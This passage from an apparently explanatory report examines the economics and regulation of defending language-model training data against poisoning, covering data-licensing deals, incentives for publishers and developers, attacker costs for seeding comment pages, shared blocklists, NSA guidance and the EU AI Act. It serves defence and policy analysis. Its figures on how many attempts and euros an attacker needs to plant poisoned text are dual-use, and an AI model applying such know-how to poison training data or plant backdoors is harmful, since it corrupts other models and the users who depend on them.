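A developer can also pay for text from publishers that control what appears on their sites. Everything-PR (2026), a trade site, tracks more than 40 such deals, though in most cases at least one side hasn't confirmed the terms. The Japan Times (2024) reported that OpenAI pays News Corp partly in credits for OpenAI's technology. The New York Times figure below comes from the Columbia Journalism Review.

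| Seller | Buyer | Reported price |
|---|---|---|
| News Corp | OpenAI | More than $250 million over five years |
| News Corp | Meta | Up to $50 million a year for at least three years |
| Reddit | Google | About $60 million a year |
| The New York Times | Amazon | $20–25 million a year |

A developer that bought from all three sellers at these prices would pay at least $130 million a year. That is about twice the computing cost of the hypothetical 400-billion-parameter model, and it would cover only a small part of the text the model would need. Smaller publishers may charge far less, since Quartz (2026) reports that rates vary by orders of magnitude. Kandpal and colleagues cite an estimate that paying the people who wrote the text in a pretraining corpus, even at low wages, would cost billions of dollars.

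These prices don't show what developers would pay for provenance alone. *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (The Media Copilot, 2026) reports that model training is becoming less common in such deals, though Amazon's deal does cover it (Axios, *NYT reaches AI licensing deal with Amazon*, 2025). *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model* (Deck, 2026) describes a scheme that pays publishers according to how AI answers use their work. A deal can also end a lawsuit, as OpenAI's did with the Brazilian newspaper Folha (Tobitt, *Who's suing AI and who's signing*, 2026).

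A licence protects against seeding only if the seller controls what appears on its site. Newspaper editors choose what they publish, but Reddit's users write its posts, including the false stories on r/poisonai. A buyer can presumably exclude such a forum once it knows about it, but the licensed text would still include posts from a less obvious campaign elsewhere on the site.

### Why each party may spend too little

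The people who could keep poisoned data out often gain little from doing so. The security researchers Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore have argued that systems often fail because those who protect them don't suffer when protection fails. Economists call the harm that falls on other people an externality.

A gardening blogger, for example, moderates comments for the blog's readers. If a polite comment would harm a model trained on it but doesn't bother readers, the blogger gains nothing by removing it and can leave it up. The developer that trains on the page can do more to prevent the harm, but may not bear all of it either. If a backdoor in an agent costs a user money, the developer may lose only some of its reputation.

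The economist Hal Varian showed that the outcome depends on how people's efforts combine. In one case, protection depends on everyone's total effort, as with comment moderation, where each site that keeps bots out removes only a few of the attacker's options. In Varian's model, whoever has the most to gain relative to their costs does the work, and everyone else relies on them.

Changing software that many sites share could raise the attacker's costs. Graf and colleagues found WordPress on 85.2 per cent of pages with comments. If new default settings kept automated comments off all the WordPress pages, an attacker who chose pages at random would need about 1.3 million attempts instead of 190,000. The cost would rise from €9,500 to about €64,000, though an attacker who could find the remaining pages cheaply would avoid much of the increase. WordPress's developers would have to do the work,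 and honest visitors might find it harder to comment.

Protection can also depend on the least careful developer. A saboteur who doesn't mind which model is affected succeeds if that developer trains on the poison, even if the others spend more on prevention. The least careful developer may be a university group with little money and few users. This doesn't apply to a seller who needs to influence one popular chatbot, because only that chatbot's developer matters.

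Some defences, such as a shared list of poisoned domains, need only one party to do the work for everyone. Suppose the list would cost $100,000 to compile and be worth $20,000 to each of 50 developers (invented figures). It would be worth $1 million in total, but no developer would pay for it alone.

Common Crawl could maintain such a list, since so many developers use its data. But the Mozilla Foundation (2024) describes it as a small nonprofit that gives away an archive of more than 9.5 petabytes, so it wouldn't earn anything by making the archive cleaner. PPC Land reports that Common Crawl also can't edit its files after publication without breaking their integrity. Each developer therefore has to remove any poison found later. Developers could fund a list together, although publishing it would show attackers which of their sites they had lost.

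### What officials ask for

Officials can shift some of these costs to the companies best placed to prevent the harm. The May 2025 guidance from the NSA and its partners is only advice, mainly for organisations that use AI, such as government agencies and defence contractors. The agencies want dataset maintainers to attach hashes to their files and periodically check their sources for changes, and they want users to discard files that don't match the hashes. They advise any organisation that can't afford to vet web-crawled data not to use it until there are better ways to establish trust. Small developers who followed this advice would lose most of their usual training text.

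The agencies also urge buyers to consider requiring a formal certificate that a dataset or model is free from known compromised data. If enough buyers insisted, developers would have a commercial reason to pay for provenance. But the word "known" weakens the certificate, because a developer that never looked for poison could honestly sign it.

They also suggest adding enough clean data to outnumber a small set of poisoned examples. But Souly and colleagues found that extra clean text made little difference.

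Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to include measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them. According to The National Law Review, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or credit assessment. Leaseurope, a leasing industry body, gives the date for systems built into products, such as medical devices, as 2 August 2028. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* confirms that the amended rules include the cybersecurity requirements.

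The duty falls on the company that provides the high-risk system, which may be built on another company's model. A firm that sells software for screening job applicants can test the software and limit what it does, but it can't search a pretraining corpus it has never seen, so it has to rely on assurances from the model's developer. The Act separately requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The summary can show where most of the text came from, but not whether 250 pages among billions contain poison.
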